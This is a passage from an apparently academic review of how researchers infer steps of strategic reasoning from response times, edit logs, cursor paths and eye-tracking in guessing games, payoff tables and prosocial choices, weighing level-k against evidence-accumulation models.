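Extra thought may make some people more generous and others less so, in which case looking for one average effect is a mistake. D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, looked for such differences among 652 people in Venice. Each person chose one of three ways to divide 96 points among four people. The most equal division gave the chooser 24 points and the most selfish gave her 30, a difference worth 18 euro cents.

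The participants then took a five-question reflection test and completed an empathy questionnaire. Part of the questionnaire measured perspective taking, or how readily they see things from other people's point of view. Players need a similar habit to reason about an opponent.

On average, response time was unrelated to generosity. Among people who scored high on perspective taking, those who took 10 seconds longer scored 0.04 lower on a generosity scale from 1 to 3. Among low scorers, those who took 10 seconds longer scored an estimated 0.05 higher, though the true difference could easily be zero. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues suggest that people who are good at perspective taking think of others straight away, and that if they think for longer, they think about what they would give up by being generous.

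The reflection test showed no such pattern. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with response time, so researchers can't use one measure in place of the other. Someone who reflects well on puzzles may still make a particular decision quickly.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is thin. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues preregistered their plan for the reflection test but added response time later. They timed only the final page, after people had seen the options in the instructions and answered questions about them, so some had probably decided before timing began. Concern for others, measured by the same questionnaire, showed the opposite pattern to perspective taking. A slow choice may well mean different things for different people, but this experiment can't show what those who chose slowly were thinking about.

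### Testing steps against preference, error and habit

In the guessing game, classifying random guesses as level-1 or level-2 can make the time per level look either too large or too small. In the illustrative population from the start, about a quarter of the "level-1" guesses and 40% of the "level-2" guesses were random. If random players take 15 seconds, true level-1 players 25 and true level-2 players 30, the level-1 group averages about 22.6 seconds and the level-2 group 24, so a true difference of 5 seconds shrinks to 1.4. The gap between the random guesses and the level-1 group is almost 8 seconds, but it doesn't measure how long a second step takes.

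Strength of preference is harder to separate from steps of reasoning, because higher-level choices are often more or less attractive than lower ones. In the ordinary 11–20 game, players might hesitate over a low request only because it gives up more certain points. Time per level is similar in the flat version, where undercutting further gives up no extra points, and this is some evidence for steps of reasoning.

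A stronger test would use the game with boxes and change which of two neighbouring levels is attractive. In one version, the box next to the 20 would hold 19 points and every box further left would hold 12, with the usual bonus of 20. In a second version, the 19 and the 12 to its left would swap places. If level 0 takes the 20, then in both versions level 1's best response is the box next to it and level 2's is the box beyond that.

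If each step takes time, people should be slower to choose the level-2 box in both versions. If people are quicker to choose what looks attractive, they should choose the box with the 19 faster wherever it is. The two explanations predict different results only in the second version, where the level-2 box holds the 19, so an experimenter who ran only the first version couldn't tell why level-2 choices were slower.

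The same design would help to detect mistakes. If the fastest players chose the two boxes in the same proportions in both versions, they would be ignoring the payoffs, like the fast students in Pittsburgh. Habit would be harder to rule out. Someone used to undercutting a rival by one might quickly choose the box next to the 20 in both versions, which would make level 1 faster even if players weren't counting steps. The experimenter could check for this by first giving players practice in a game where undercutting by two wins the bonus, then seeing whether level 1 was still the faster choice.

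## Edits and provisional choices before submission

A response time is a single total, so an experimenter has to guess how the player divided it among steps of reasoning. If the player can change her selection on the screen before submitting, the computer can also record each selection, called a provisional choice, and each change from one selection to another, called an edit. An edit log contains the time of the first selection, the number of edits, the direction and size of each edit, and the time of the last edit.

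Suppose a player of the two-thirds guessing game selects 50 after 8 seconds, changes it to 33 after 25 seconds and to 22 after 60 seconds, and then submits. She seems to have taken two steps of reasoning, the first in 17 seconds and the second in 35.

The path is also much harder to produce by chance than the final number. If a player picks three numbers at random from 1 to 100, the last has a 9% chance of falling between 19 and 27. The chance that all three fit the path, with the first near 50 (45 to 55) and the second near 33 (28 to 41), is about 0.14%. If she picks 52 numbers at random, there is a 7% chance that three in a row fit, so the path is more convincing in a short log than in a long one.

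### Paying for every second

A player who does all her thinking before she clicks leaves no edits. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015), in *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games*, addressed this by paying for provisional choices, a method they call the choice process protocol. Sixty undergraduates at New York University saw buttons numbered 1 to 100 for 180 seconds and could change their selection as often as they liked. At the end, the computer drew one second at random, and only the number selected at that second counted.

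Students in the main experiment played against numbers that eight other students had already chosen, not against each other. The eight had played an ordinary guessing game a few days earlier, with 180 seconds to write down a number. A student in the main experiment won $10 if her number was closer than any of theirs to two thirds of the eight's average. Since their numbers were already fixed, she had no reason to edit hers in anticipation of other people's edits.

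If x_t is the number she has selected at second t, her chance of winning is

(1/180) × [P(x_1 wins) + P(x_2 wins) + … + P(x_180 wins)].

She therefore does best by always selecting the number she currently thinks most likely to win and switching as soon as she changes her mind. But the incentive is weak. If a new number raises her chance of winning by 10 percentage points, waiting ten seconds to select it costs her about 6 cents. A better number is also worth less the later she finds it. In Alaoui and Penta's terms, another step at second t is worth only (180 − t)/180 of what it is worth in the ordinary game, so she has less reason to keep thinking.

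To check whether the payment rule changed behaviour, Agranov and colleagues had two control groups play against the same eight past players and paid these groups only for their final choice. One group of 66 students had 30 seconds, and the other, of 62, had 180 seconds. In all three groups, the researchers left out students who already knew the game, about a quarter of the total.

| | Average choice | Median choice |
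|---|---|---|
| Control group with 30 seconds | 42.8 | 42 |
| Choice process group at second 30 | 41.7 | 42 |
| Control group with 180 seconds | 36.4 | 33 |
| Choice process group at second 180 | 36.7 | 33 |

Choices under the protocol did not differ significantly from those of the matching control group. One person's path can therefore stand in for several groups with different time limits, at least on average. But the comparison covers only the numbers people chose, so the payment rule may still have made them click more often.

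Both control groups faced opponents who had had three minutes, which also helps to separate the effect of a player's own haste from the effect of expecting others to be hasty. The hurried group chose numbers 6.4 higher on average than the other, as we would expect if time pressure cuts reasoning short. The difference is about 1.8 standard errors, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Many edits and little understanding

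In this game, 64 does at least as well as any higher number, whatever the eight past players chose. Agranov and colleagues called a student naive if her selected number was above 64 at any point from second 40 onwards. They ignored the first 40 seconds because some people click before they have taken in the rules.

By this definition, 28 of the 60 students (46.7%) were naive. Only about 10% finished on a number above 64, so final choices would have revealed few of the naive students. The researchers compare three students who finished on 33 and would all count as level 1, but who reached that number in completely different ways.

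| | Naive students | Sophisticated students |
|---|---|---|
| Average number selected | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Average time of first selection | 6.5 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| Average number of edits | 51.2 | 9.3 |
| Average time of last edit | 163 seconds | 97 seconds |

The naive students changed their number about once every three seconds, which is hardly long enough to work out a best response, so their much higher number of edits is not good evidence that they reasoned more deeply. The number of edits also varied widely within each group. The standard deviations were 56 edits for the naive students and 19 for the others, each larger than the group's average, so a few people must have clicked constantly while many clicked much less.

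The direction of the edits was more informative than their number. Over the three minutes, the sophisticated students' provisional choices fell nearly three times as fast as those of the naive students, which averaged 53 in the first minute, 50 in the second and 51 in the third. So in this experiment, many edits were mostly a sign of confusion, and the evidence of reasoning was the fall in the students' choices.

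Results from separate learning tasks give this interpretation some support. According to *The Process of Choice in Guessing Games* (2010), an earlier version of the study, the people whose sophistication grew most during the game also did best on those tasks.

### Does the definition produce the result?

Frequent editing makes a student more likely to count as naive, whatever she understands. A number picked at random has a 36% chance of being above 64, so a student who picks one at random and keeps it has a 64% chance of counting as sophisticated. If she picks ten random numbers after second 40, she counts as sophisticated only if none of them is above 64, and the chance of that is about 1%.

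If 60 students all chose at random, with half selecting one number and half selecting 50 numbers, about 11 of the first half and all 30 of the second would count as naive. The naive group would average 37 selections and the "sophisticated" group one, even though nobody understood the game better than anyone else.

The definition could also misclassify a restless student who understands the game well. Suppose each of her later selections has a 3% chance of being above 64 because of a slip or a whim. Her chance of being called naive is then 24% with nine selections and 79% with 51.

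Most naive students probably weren't like her. Someone who slipped would presumably correct the mistake quickly and spend almost no time above 64, but the naive students spent 38% of the first minute there, 27% of the second and 36% of the third. Students choosing at random would be there 36% of the time.

It is harder to rule out that the sophisticated group includes confused students who rarely clicked. The group's average of 33.6 is close both to what level 1 predicts and to 32.5, the average of random numbers from 1 to 64. The group's average also falls over time partly because the definition allows sophisticated students to choose above 64 in the first 40 seconds but not afterwards. Still, the average for all 60 students fell from 41.7 at second 30 to 36.7 at the end, and the definition can't have caused that fall because everyone is included.

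Probability matching may also produce edits. People who have to make the same guess repeatedly often divide their guesses in proportion to the chances instead of always choosing the most likely option. For example, a student might think that 33 has a 30% chance of winning and 22 a 20% chance. If she spends 60% of the time on 33 and 40% on 22, she has a 26% chance of winning, compared with 30% if she stays on 33, and the log fills with edits even though her opinion never changed.

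Agranov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. They reply that their definition of a naive player makes no assumption about how people switch. That is true, but people who switch a lot are still more likely to meet it.

They also tried a second way to find naive players, which would work in games where no option is clearly bad. It uses the standard deviation of a student's choices in the last 90 seconds. Of the 37 students with a standard deviation of 10 or less, 30 were sophisticated by the original definition, compared with 2 of the other 23. The two methods agree well, but they aren't independent, because someone whose choices range widely is likely to go above 64 at some point.

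The time of the last edit similarly overlaps with the number of edits. If edits come at random moments, a student who makes one edit will make it at second 90 on average, and a student who makes nine will make her last at about second 162. A researcher who treated a high number of edits and a late final edit as separate evidence of confusion would count much of the same evidence twice.

### Edits that earn nothing

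In most experiments, only the submitted choice counts, and players edit for their own convenience. *Enhanced Choice Experiments* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) reports evidence that such edits can still be informative. People chose from a list of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written as a sum such as "seven plus three minus two". One version of the experiment paid them the amount they had selected at a random moment, and the other paid them only for their final choice.

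People missed the largest amount 44% of the time in the first version and 38% in the second. Caplin and Dean expected a difference in this direction, because someone who finds a larger amount late is certain to benefit only when the final choice determines the payment. People in the second version also changed their selections along the way, although they earned nothing by doing so. In both versions, most changes were to a larger amount.

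In this task, a long log usually indicates progress, whereas in the guessing game it mostly indicated confusion. This is probably because anyone who works out a sum here knows exactly what that option is worth and can keep the better of two. In the guessing game, a number's worth depends on what other people choose, so a confused player can click on 71 and see nothing wrong with it.

Ordinary interfaces also distort the log. If a slider starts at 50 and a player drags it to 22, it passes through 33. A log of every position would then contain 50, 33 and 22 in the order that step-by-step reasoning would produce, even if she had settled on 22 before she touched the mouse. It would also include 50 although she never chose it. In the experiment with sums, every round started on an option worth $0, so nobody had a reason to stay with the default.

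Text boxes also create false edits, because typing 22 first enters a 2. When provisional choices don't affect payment, a player has no reason to click until she has finished thinking, so a log with no edits could come from someone who reasoned through three steps in her head or someone who picked a number at random.

### First and last choices in 19 games

Avoyan, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Planned vs. Actual Attention*, used the choice process protocol to find out in which games people change their choices as they think. Forty students had 60 seconds for each of 19 games with two options, A and B. Their opponents were again people who had already played. The table shows five of the games and the level-k model's predictions if level-0 players pick at random.

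| Game | Chose B at second 1 | Chose B at second 60 | Level-k prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes: both want to match, but the student prefers A and her opponent B | 15% | 55% | A at level 1, B at level 2 |
| Pure coordination: both want to match, and both prefer A | 7% | 0% | A at every level |
| One player wants to match and the other to differ | 23% | 60% | No preference at any level |
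| Prisoner's dilemma: B always earns more, but both do better if both choose A | 23% | 68% | B at every level |
| All payoffs identical | 7.5% | 15% | No preference at any level |

Students' choices in the first two games fit step-by-step reasoning. They moved from the level-1 choice towards the level-2 choice in the first game, and stayed with A in the second, where further steps give no reason to leave it. But they moved almost as much in the third game as in the first, although the levels give no reason to prefer either option in the third.

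When all the payoffs were the same, more than nine in ten students clicked A first. People apparently tend to do this whatever the game, so the first selection may be weak evidence of what they thought. A better design would swap the labels and positions of the two options at random.

A is the cooperative option in the prisoner's dilemma, so this matters for the debate about intuitive cooperation. The share choosing B rose from 23% to 68%. This could be because people had a generous impulse and then calculated, as Rand and his co-authors would predict, but some of the rise could also come from people who first clicked A without thinking and then switched.

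Other experiments that compared the same person's early and late choices don't show a general move towards selfishness. *Thinking Fast and Slow* (Kessler, Kivimaki and Niederle, 2017) found that people could become either more selfish or more generous over time. According to Avoyan and colleagues' summary, the direction depended on how efficient cooperation was. A later version, *Please Take a Minute* (Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues, 2023), concluded that people care more about social efficiency as they deliberate over a minute. A habit of clicking the same button first couldn't by itself produce movement in both directions.

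Avoyan and colleagues also tested whether people can tell in advance how much thought a game will need. They showed 62 students each pair of games for ten seconds, then asked them to divide a fixed amount of thinking time between the two games. The students had a reason to plan carefully because they would later play one pair under the limits they set. They played the other pairs without a time limit while an eye-tracker recorded how long they looked at each game.

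The planned and actual shares of time were uncorrelated (r = −0.02), and 74% of the students were wrong by more than 10 percentage points on average. They planned to spend more time on games with large payoffs, but when they played, large payoffs mattered less and strategy mattered more. If one game left two options open to a player who reasons carefully and the other left only one, students gave the first about 8 percentage points more of their time.

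Ten seconds weren't enough for these students to predict even which of two simple games would take them longer. This is a problem for Gonçalves's idea that people give up quickly on very hard problems, because doing so would require them to see the difficulty in advance.

### The path of the cursor

Some psychologists use the cursor's path between clicks as a continuous record of hesitation. Usually, a person starts at the bottom of the screen and clicks on an option in one of the upper corners. If the other option attracts her, her path should bend towards it. Kieslich and Hilbig (2014), in *Cognitive conflict in social dilemmas*, describe an early test in which people heard an instruction to click on a picture of candy. Their paths bent more when the other picture showed a candle, which sounds similar, than when it showed a jacket.

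Kieslich and Hilbig tracked the mouse movements of 116 people through 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and two similar games. They measured the greatest distance between each mouse path and a straight line from its start to its end. Paths bent more when people chose selfishly than when they cooperated, by about a third of a standard deviation. This held even in the prisoner's dilemma, where people cooperated only 25% of the time. Kieslich and Hilbig took this as support for the idea that cooperation is the spontaneous response.

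However, the pattern was reversed for 37% of participants, and it was stronger among people who cooperated more often (r = 0.46). We would expect this if people simply hesitate when they act against their usual preference, and Kieslich and Hilbig acknowledge that a single process of evidence accumulation could explain their results.

Myrseth and Wollbrant (2015), in *Less cognitive conflict does not imply choice of the default option*, object that a bent path doesn't show whether someone followed an impulse or resisted it. A person who hesitates and then chooses selfishly may have overcome a generous impulse, or she may have tried to resist a selfish one and failed. In a guessing game, a path that bends towards 33 on its way to 22 could similarly come from a player who took one step of reasoning and then another, or from one who liked both numbers.

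The distance the cursor travels is even harder to interpret. In *Mouse-tracking as a tool for investigating strategic behavior in Public Goods Game*, Benachour, Medvedev and Zinchenko (2025) had people in Russia and Switzerland choose a contribution from a row of buttons. The cursor travelled roughly 10% further for high contributions than for low or medium ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more deliberation.

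But high contributions were also the fastest. They took an average of 2.2 seconds in the Swiss group, compared with 3.1 for low ones, and 3.9 seconds in the Russian group, compared with 8.1. Benachour and colleagues acknowledge that the layout may have made the path to the high buttons longer. Their measures mostly did not distinguish between people with different strategies, such as those who gave more when others did and those who gave less.

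Evidence from outside games is no more encouraging. *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023) reports an online task in which people made decisions with help from an AI assessment. They moved the cursor further when they were less confident in their own judgement, but the whole statistical model explained only 0.9% of the variation in distance.

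Some cursor movements have nothing to do with the choice. Several of Kieslich and Hilbig's participants moved the mouse while they read the payoffs, although the main result held when the researchers excluded those rounds. The position of information on the screen also affects cursor movement. *Lost to translation* describes a task in which people sort digits into those above and below 5. They tend to start towards the side where the digit appears before correcting course. A player might likewise drift towards a large payoff because of where it is on the screen. Mouse movements are easier to interpret when players have to use the mouse to open boxes that hide the payoffs.

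### What to record

A useful edit log has to separate changes of mind from other clicks. That requires more than a list of the numbers selected.

| What to record | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Time of the first selection | An immediate click from one that may follow some thought |
| Each selection and how long it stood | A slip from a number the player was willing to keep |
| Direction and size of each edit | Movement along the chain of best responses from wandering |
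| Returns to an earlier selection | New ideas from switching back and forth |
| Time of the last edit | Settling on an answer from clicking until time runs out |
| Starting position, layout and each click, drag or keystroke | The player's own selections from those the interface creates |
| Whether provisional choices could earn money | A log of current best guesses from one that may begin after the thinking has ended |

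In the guessing game, the size of an edit can help show whether a player is reasoning in steps. A player who changes her guess from 33 to 22 has multiplied it by two thirds, as a further step of reasoning requires. One who moves from 33 to 31, then to 28 and 25, may only feel that lower is better.

The number of edits is also worth keeping if the experimenter knows how much each person clicks when there is nothing to work out. She could measure this with a short practice task in which players select numbers shown on the screen and can change their selection freely. A hierarchical model could then allow for each person's usual rate of clicking. Fifty edits from someone who also clicked constantly in the practice task would be much weaker evidence of confusion than fifty from someone who clicked only when necessary.

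## What players look at before they choose

An edit log shows the options a player tried, but not the information she used. To predict what her opponent will do, she usually needs to know what the opponent stands to gain. If that information is on the screen, a researcher can record whether she looked at it, when, and what she looked at next. Each inspection of a piece of information is called a lookup.

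### Hidden boxes and eye-trackers

Researchers have two ways to record what players look at. In Mouselab, a program designed for studying individual decisions, boxes hide the numbers on the screen and the player opens them one at a time with the mouse. An eye-tracker is a camera that records where the player is looking while every number stays visible. The eyes move in jumps, and people take in information during the pauses between them, called fixations.

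Mouselab leaves little doubt about what a player saw, but it slows players down. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had players click to open a box and click again to close it before opening another. Each game took one to three minutes. In *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice*, Stewart, Gächter and colleagues (2015) used an eye-tracker and simpler games. Their players made about 17 fixations per game, averaging 0.29 seconds each, for a total of about five seconds.

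People look again instead of remembering, and glance at numbers they don't need, when a lookup takes a fraction of a second. They have more reason to open only the boxes they expect to use if each lookup takes two clicks. The layout also affects the order of lookups. Many of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's players began by opening all six boxes in the order they appeared on the screen.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford let 17 of their 88 players see all the numbers throughout, to check whether hiding them changed behaviour. The two groups' guesses did not differ significantly, but the 17 made up 19% of all players and only 7% to 11% of those who followed one rule exactly in ten or more of the 16 games. The numbers are small, but opening boxes one by one may encourage people to put the contents into a formula, so Mouselab may produce some of the reasoning it is meant to record.

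Eye-trackers don't slow players down, but they leave more doubt about what a player took in, because she can notice a number beside the one she is looking at or think about one she remembers. Stewart and colleagues used small print so that players had to look directly at each payoff to read it.

### What each level has to inspect

The levels differ in which payoffs a player needs. In the table below, each cell gives the player's payoff first and her opponent's second.

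| | Opponent picks Left | Opponent picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| She picks Top | 8, 3 | 2, 6 |
| She picks Bottom | 4, 4 | 5, 7 |

A level-1 player picks Top because it gives her an average payoff of 5 against random play, while Bottom gives her 4.5. She can work this out from her own four payoffs without looking at the opponent's.

A level-2 player looks first at her opponent's payoffs. Left pays him 3.5 on average and Right pays 6.5, so a level-1 opponent will pick Right. She then compares her own two payoffs in that column, 2 and 5, and picks Bottom. She doesn't need to know her payoffs in the Left column, 8 and 4.

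A level-3 player first looks at her own four payoffs, because her level-2 opponent expects her to be level 1 and so to pick Top. She then checks how he would respond to Top, where Right pays him 6 and Left pays him 3. Since she expects him to choose Right, she compares her own payoffs in that column, 2 from Top and 5 from Bottom, and picks Bottom.

| Level | Choice | Payoffs she needs, in order |
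|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | Her own four |
| 2 | Bottom | The opponent's four, then her own two under Right |
| 3 | Bottom | Her own four, then the opponent's two beside Top, then her own two under Right |

Levels 2 and 3 make the same choice here, so the choice can't separate them, but the lookups might.

### Why looking is not calculating

A player who looks at the opponent's payoffs may not have done the level-2 calculation. She may be reading the whole table to understand the game, or checking whether an outcome is fair.

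Lookups are much better at ruling out a kind of reasoning than at confirming it. Suppose that every level-2 player looks at the opponent's payoffs, and so do 80% of everyone else. Looking is then only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely among level-2 players as among the rest. If a player has a 50% chance of being level 2 before we observe her, that chance rises to 56% if she looks and falls to zero if she doesn't.

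Researchers try to learn more from lookups by studying their order. A move from one payoff straight to another, which they call a transition, suggests that the player is comparing the two. There is some experimental support for this. Stewart and colleagues cite work by Arieli, Ben-Ami and Rubinstein (2011), who told people how to choose between lotteries. Those who had to calculate expected values made different transitions from those who had to trade one feature off against another.

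A rule about the order of lookups can also be too strict. One of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's players made exactly the level-1 guess in nine games. The scoring rule required her to look at her partner's lower and upper limits consecutively, but in nine games she never did. She usually looked at her own target in between, which is just as sensible a way to collect the same three numbers. The researchers' formal test left her unclassified, although they thought she was probably level 1.

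### Looking ahead in bargaining

Economists first used Mouselab in games to study backward induction, which means reasoning from the last stage of a game back to the first. Johnson, Camerer, Sen and Rymon (2002) used a three-round bargaining game in which two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money. The sum shrank after each rejected offer. Boxes hid the sum available in each round.

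Suppose the sums are $8, $4 and $2, Anne proposes in the first and third rounds, and both players care only about money. If they reach the third round, Anne can keep almost all of the $2, because Bob gets nothing if he refuses. In the second round, Bob therefore has to offer her about $2 of the $4, leaving about $2 for him. In the first round, Anne needs to offer him only about $2 of the $8. She can't work this out without opening the later boxes.

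Johnson and his co-authors concluded that untrained players don't reason backwards in this way. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014) reported in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?* that players who failed to look ahead tended to be the ones who departed from equilibrium.

An offer of half the money is hard to interpret without the lookups. Anne may be fair-minded, or afraid that Bob will reject a low offer out of anger, or unaware that the later rounds matter. If she never opens the later boxes, she can't have calculated the equilibrium offer and then rejected it as unfair. But she may have decided to split the money equally before she started, and so had no reason to open them. Johnson and his co-authors also found that instruction could change how people played, which suggests that some players hadn't thought of looking ahead.

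### Guesses and searches together

Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001) applied Mouselab to payoff tables. They worked out which payoffs each of nine possible types of player must open, and which pairs she must open consecutively. According to Stewart and colleagues' summary, searches and choices fitted levels 1 and 2 best. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also taught some players game theory, and these players compared payoffs across their own options more often than untrained players did, so the untrained players probably weren't using the textbook methods.

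When a payoff table has few options, a player can easily match a level's predicted choice by luck. Costa-Gomes and Crawford made this very unlikely by using guessing games with hundreds of possible numbers. As in the games that Georganas and his co-authors used, each player tries to match her partner's guess multiplied by her own target. Each player has a lower limit, an upper limit and a target, and six boxes hide these numbers for the two players.

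In one game, the player had limits of 300 and 500 and a target of 0.7, while her partner had limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 1.5. A level-1 player expects her partner to guess 500 on average, halfway between his limits, so she guesses 0.7 × 500 = 350. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner to guess 1.5 × 400 = 600, so she guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. Her equilibrium guess is 500.

A level-1 player needs only her partner's two limits and her own target. She can ignore her own limits because the computer moves any guess outside them to the nearest permitted number. A level-2 player needs all six boxes. So a level-1 player sometimes has to look at information about her partner, and what she can ignore depends on how the game presents its payoffs.

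Of the 88 players, 43 matched a single rule exactly in at least seven of the 16 games. Twenty of them followed level 1, twelve followed level 2, three followed level 3 and eight followed the equilibrium.

The researchers then scored how directly each player made the lookups her rule needs. If a rule needs six lookups and she completes them within her first eight, she scores 0.75. They counted from either the start or the end of her search, because some players look around before they calculate and others afterwards. Players who guessed like level 2 also mostly searched like level 2. Of the eleven players with hidden boxes who made exact level-2 guesses in at least half the games, ten scored two thirds or more for level 2 in over 60% of their games.

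However, a high score is weaker evidence of how a player reasoned than it seems. Many players opened all six boxes in order at the start, and many checked their own limits again at the end. A player who did only that would score 0.75 for level 2, whatever she was thinking.

Adding search data to the guesses changed few results. Costa-Gomes and Crawford could confidently classify 58 players from guesses alone and 55 from guesses and searches together. The search data moved two players from level 2 to level 1 and made the labels of several others less certain. It had little influence because the levels predict guesses much more precisely than searches, so the guesses counted for nearly six times as much in the statistical model.

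### Looking at a payoff that can't occur

Brocas and colleagues designed a game in which deeper reasoning requires a lookup that seems pointless. The computer picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. Each then decides whether to bet. If both bet, their payoffs depend on the letter. Otherwise, each receives a fixed sum.

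In one of the games, the fixed sum is 10 and player 2 earns 0 from a bet if the letter is A. If she knows that it is A, she won't bet. If player 1 knows the letter is A or B, she should realise that player 2 will bet only if it is B. A bet pays player 1 less than 10 when the letter is B, so she shouldn't bet either. To see this, player 1 has to look at player 2's payoff for A.

Player 2 faces the hardest case when she knows that the letter is B or C. She has to predict what player 1 will do after learning that it is A or B. That depends on what player 1 expects her to do if it is A, so she has to look at her own payoff for A, although she knows that she can't receive it. Few people would look at that payoff for its own sake, but someone who opens every box out of habit would see it too.

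Players chose the equilibrium action about half the time in the simpler of these two situations and a quarter of the time in the harder one. Those who looked at all the necessary payoffs were two to five times as likely to choose it as those who didn't. Brocas and colleagues then sorted players into four groups by their lookups and choices:

- 12% usually looked at the necessary payoffs and chose the equilibrium, as a level-3 player would.
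- 21% often looked at the right payoffs but drew the wrong conclusion, which doesn't fit any level well.
- The remaining 67% were in two groups. One resembled level 2, looking and choosing well only in the simpler situation. The other, the largest of the four, resembled level 1, looking less and rarely choosing the equilibrium.

The 21% show why making a lookup that a calculation requires doesn't prove that the player did the calculation. The resemblance to levels is weaker evidence than it appears, because the sorting used lookups and choices together. When a group matches level 3 on both, one measure therefore doesn't confirm the other.

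The level-3 group earned less than the two middle groups because its opponents often failed to play the equilibrium in the harder situation. Brocas and colleagues considered whether the middle groups were right not to look further, given their opponents, but leaned towards the view that they were lucky.

### Following the steps across a map

In most games, a player can read the numbers and then reason in her head. Chen, Huang and Wang (2017), in *A Window of Cognition*, designed a game that encourages players to move their eyes over a grid as they reason. Two players each choose a square, and each wants hers to be a given distance and direction from the other's.

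Suppose Anne wants to be two squares above Bob, Bob wants to be three squares to the right of Anne, and a level-0 player picks the centre. A level-1 Anne looks at the centre and then two squares up. A level-2 Anne looks at the centre, then three squares to the right, where she expects a level-1 Bob to go, and then two squares up. Counting squares on the screen is easier than remembering them, so each step of reasoning should show in where the player looks.

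Chen and colleagues tracked the eyes of 17 people at the California Institute of Technology while they played 24 of these games. They assigned each person the level that best explained the sequence of her lookups, and another that best explained her choices. Based on lookups, they classified one person as level 0, six as level 1, four as level 2, four as level 3 and two as following the equilibrium. The two methods gave the same result for ten of the 17 people. If the levels based on choices had the same mix but were unrelated to those based on lookups, we would expect about four matches.

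This is some of the best evidence that people carry out the steps of the level-k model, because the two classifications use different data. But the sample is small, and the researchers compared only levels and equilibrium, so they would have assigned the nearest level even to a person whose gaze didn't follow any level closely.

The lookups also seemed to show where reasoning starts, which choices rarely do. Most players looked first at the centre of the grid, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these players expected a level-0 player to choose the centre. However, each game began with a calibration check that made players look at the centre of the screen, so their first lookups may partly reflect where their eyes already were.

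### Three patterns of attention in payoff tables

Polonio, Di Guida and Coricelli (2015) tracked people's eye movements as they looked at payoff tables, and grouped the people by how their gaze moved between payoffs alone, before considering their choices. *Gaze patterns disclose the link between cognitive reflection and sophistication* (Zonca, Coricelli and Polonio, 2020) summarises the three groups. Some people looked mainly at their own payoffs and chose like level-1 players. Others mostly compared the two players' payoffs within a cell and looked for an outcome that suited both. The third group spread their attention over the table, and their gaze and choices both fitted level 2.

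The players who compared payoffs within cells often looked at the opponent's payoffs but did not use them to predict the opponent's choice. A researcher who counted only those looks could easily have mistaken these players for level-2 players.

In experiments by Zonca and colleagues, people with higher scores on a reflection test made more of the comparisons that reveal the opponent's best option, and chose at higher levels. Gaze statistically accounted for the whole link between reflection scores and choices. This fits the finding from Cologne that response time rose with level mainly among students who did well on such a test. Low scorers may often choose without understanding what the opponent wants.

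### Gaze that fits accumulation instead of levels

The strongest evidence against step-by-step reasoning comes from Stewart and colleagues, who tracked the eyes of 54 students at Warwick University in 64 games with two options per player, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. They described all the common eye movements statistically and asked which model could produce them, rather than checking only for the lookups that levels of reasoning require.

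Choices alone fitted the level-k model well. The best mixture had 20% of players at level 0, 55% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. But an accumulation model, in which evidence builds up in proportion to the difference between the two rows' payoffs, fitted the choices well too. The two models differed over the process:

| What Stewart and colleagues observed | Levels | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions took longest when players as a group were evenly split between the options | Not predicted | Predicted |
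| From about halfway through, players looked more and more at the row they went on to choose | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Each move of the eyes to a row made that row more likely to be chosen | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Players often compared their own payoff with the opponent's in the same cell | Not predicted | No clear prediction |
| Players looked at their own payoffs more, with 59% of fixations | Predicted for odd levels | No prediction |

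Even transitions that make no sense as comparisons were linked to the choice. For example, players who moved from their own payoff in the bottom row to their opponent's payoff in a different column of the top row were more likely to choose the top row. Of the 15 kinds of transition most strongly linked to choice, 11 were of this sort. A simple explanation is that the choice depended on how often players moved to a row, not on which payoffs they compared.

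The mix of eye movements also hardly changed from game to game, although players made nearly twice as many movements in more finely balanced games. The length of a fixation changed little during a decision, whereas it might have changed more if players had first read the table and then stopped to calculate.

The result is weaker evidence against level 1 than against higher levels. A level-1 player picks the row with the higher total payoff, and the accumulation model adds up evidence about the difference between those totals. A player could therefore ignore what the opponent wants, as level 1 assumes, and still reach her choice by accumulating evidence. Stewart and colleagues tested a version of level-k in which the player looks at each necessary payoff once and calculates without error, which few people would do.

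It is also uncertain whether looking at a row leads players to choose it. Looking may build up support for the row, but a player who has already settled on a row may look at it while she prepares to press the key. The last fixation alone matched the player's choice 70% of the time, which would be expected under either explanation.

### Accumulating beliefs as well as preferences

The simplest accumulation models leave out the opponent's reasoning. *The Dual Accumulator Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making* (Golman, Bhatia and Kane, 2019) adds it with two sets of quantities that build up together. One represents how much the player likes each of her own options, and the other represents how much she thinks the opponent likes each of his.

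In each round, a player imagines her opponent choosing one of his options, more likely one that stands out or that she thinks he likes. Each of her own options then gains support according to its payoff against that choice. Next she imagines choosing one of her own options, usually one she currently likes, and each of his options gains support according to his payoff from it. After a limited number of rounds, she chooses her option with the most support.

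In the small payoff table above, she begins by imagining Left and Right about equally often. Top gains 5 per round on average and Bottom 4.5, so Top takes the lead, as it would for a level-1 player. Right gains 6 or 7 in each round and Left only 3 or 4, so she imagines Right more and more often. If she imagines Right with probability q, Top gains an average of 8 − 6q per round and Bottom gains 4 + q. Bottom gains faster once q is above 4/7, or about 57%, and eventually overtakes Top if she continues for long enough.

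She would therefore look like a level-1 player if she stopped early and a level-2 player if she stopped late. Longer response times would still go with more strategic choices, even though she never reasoned in distinct steps.

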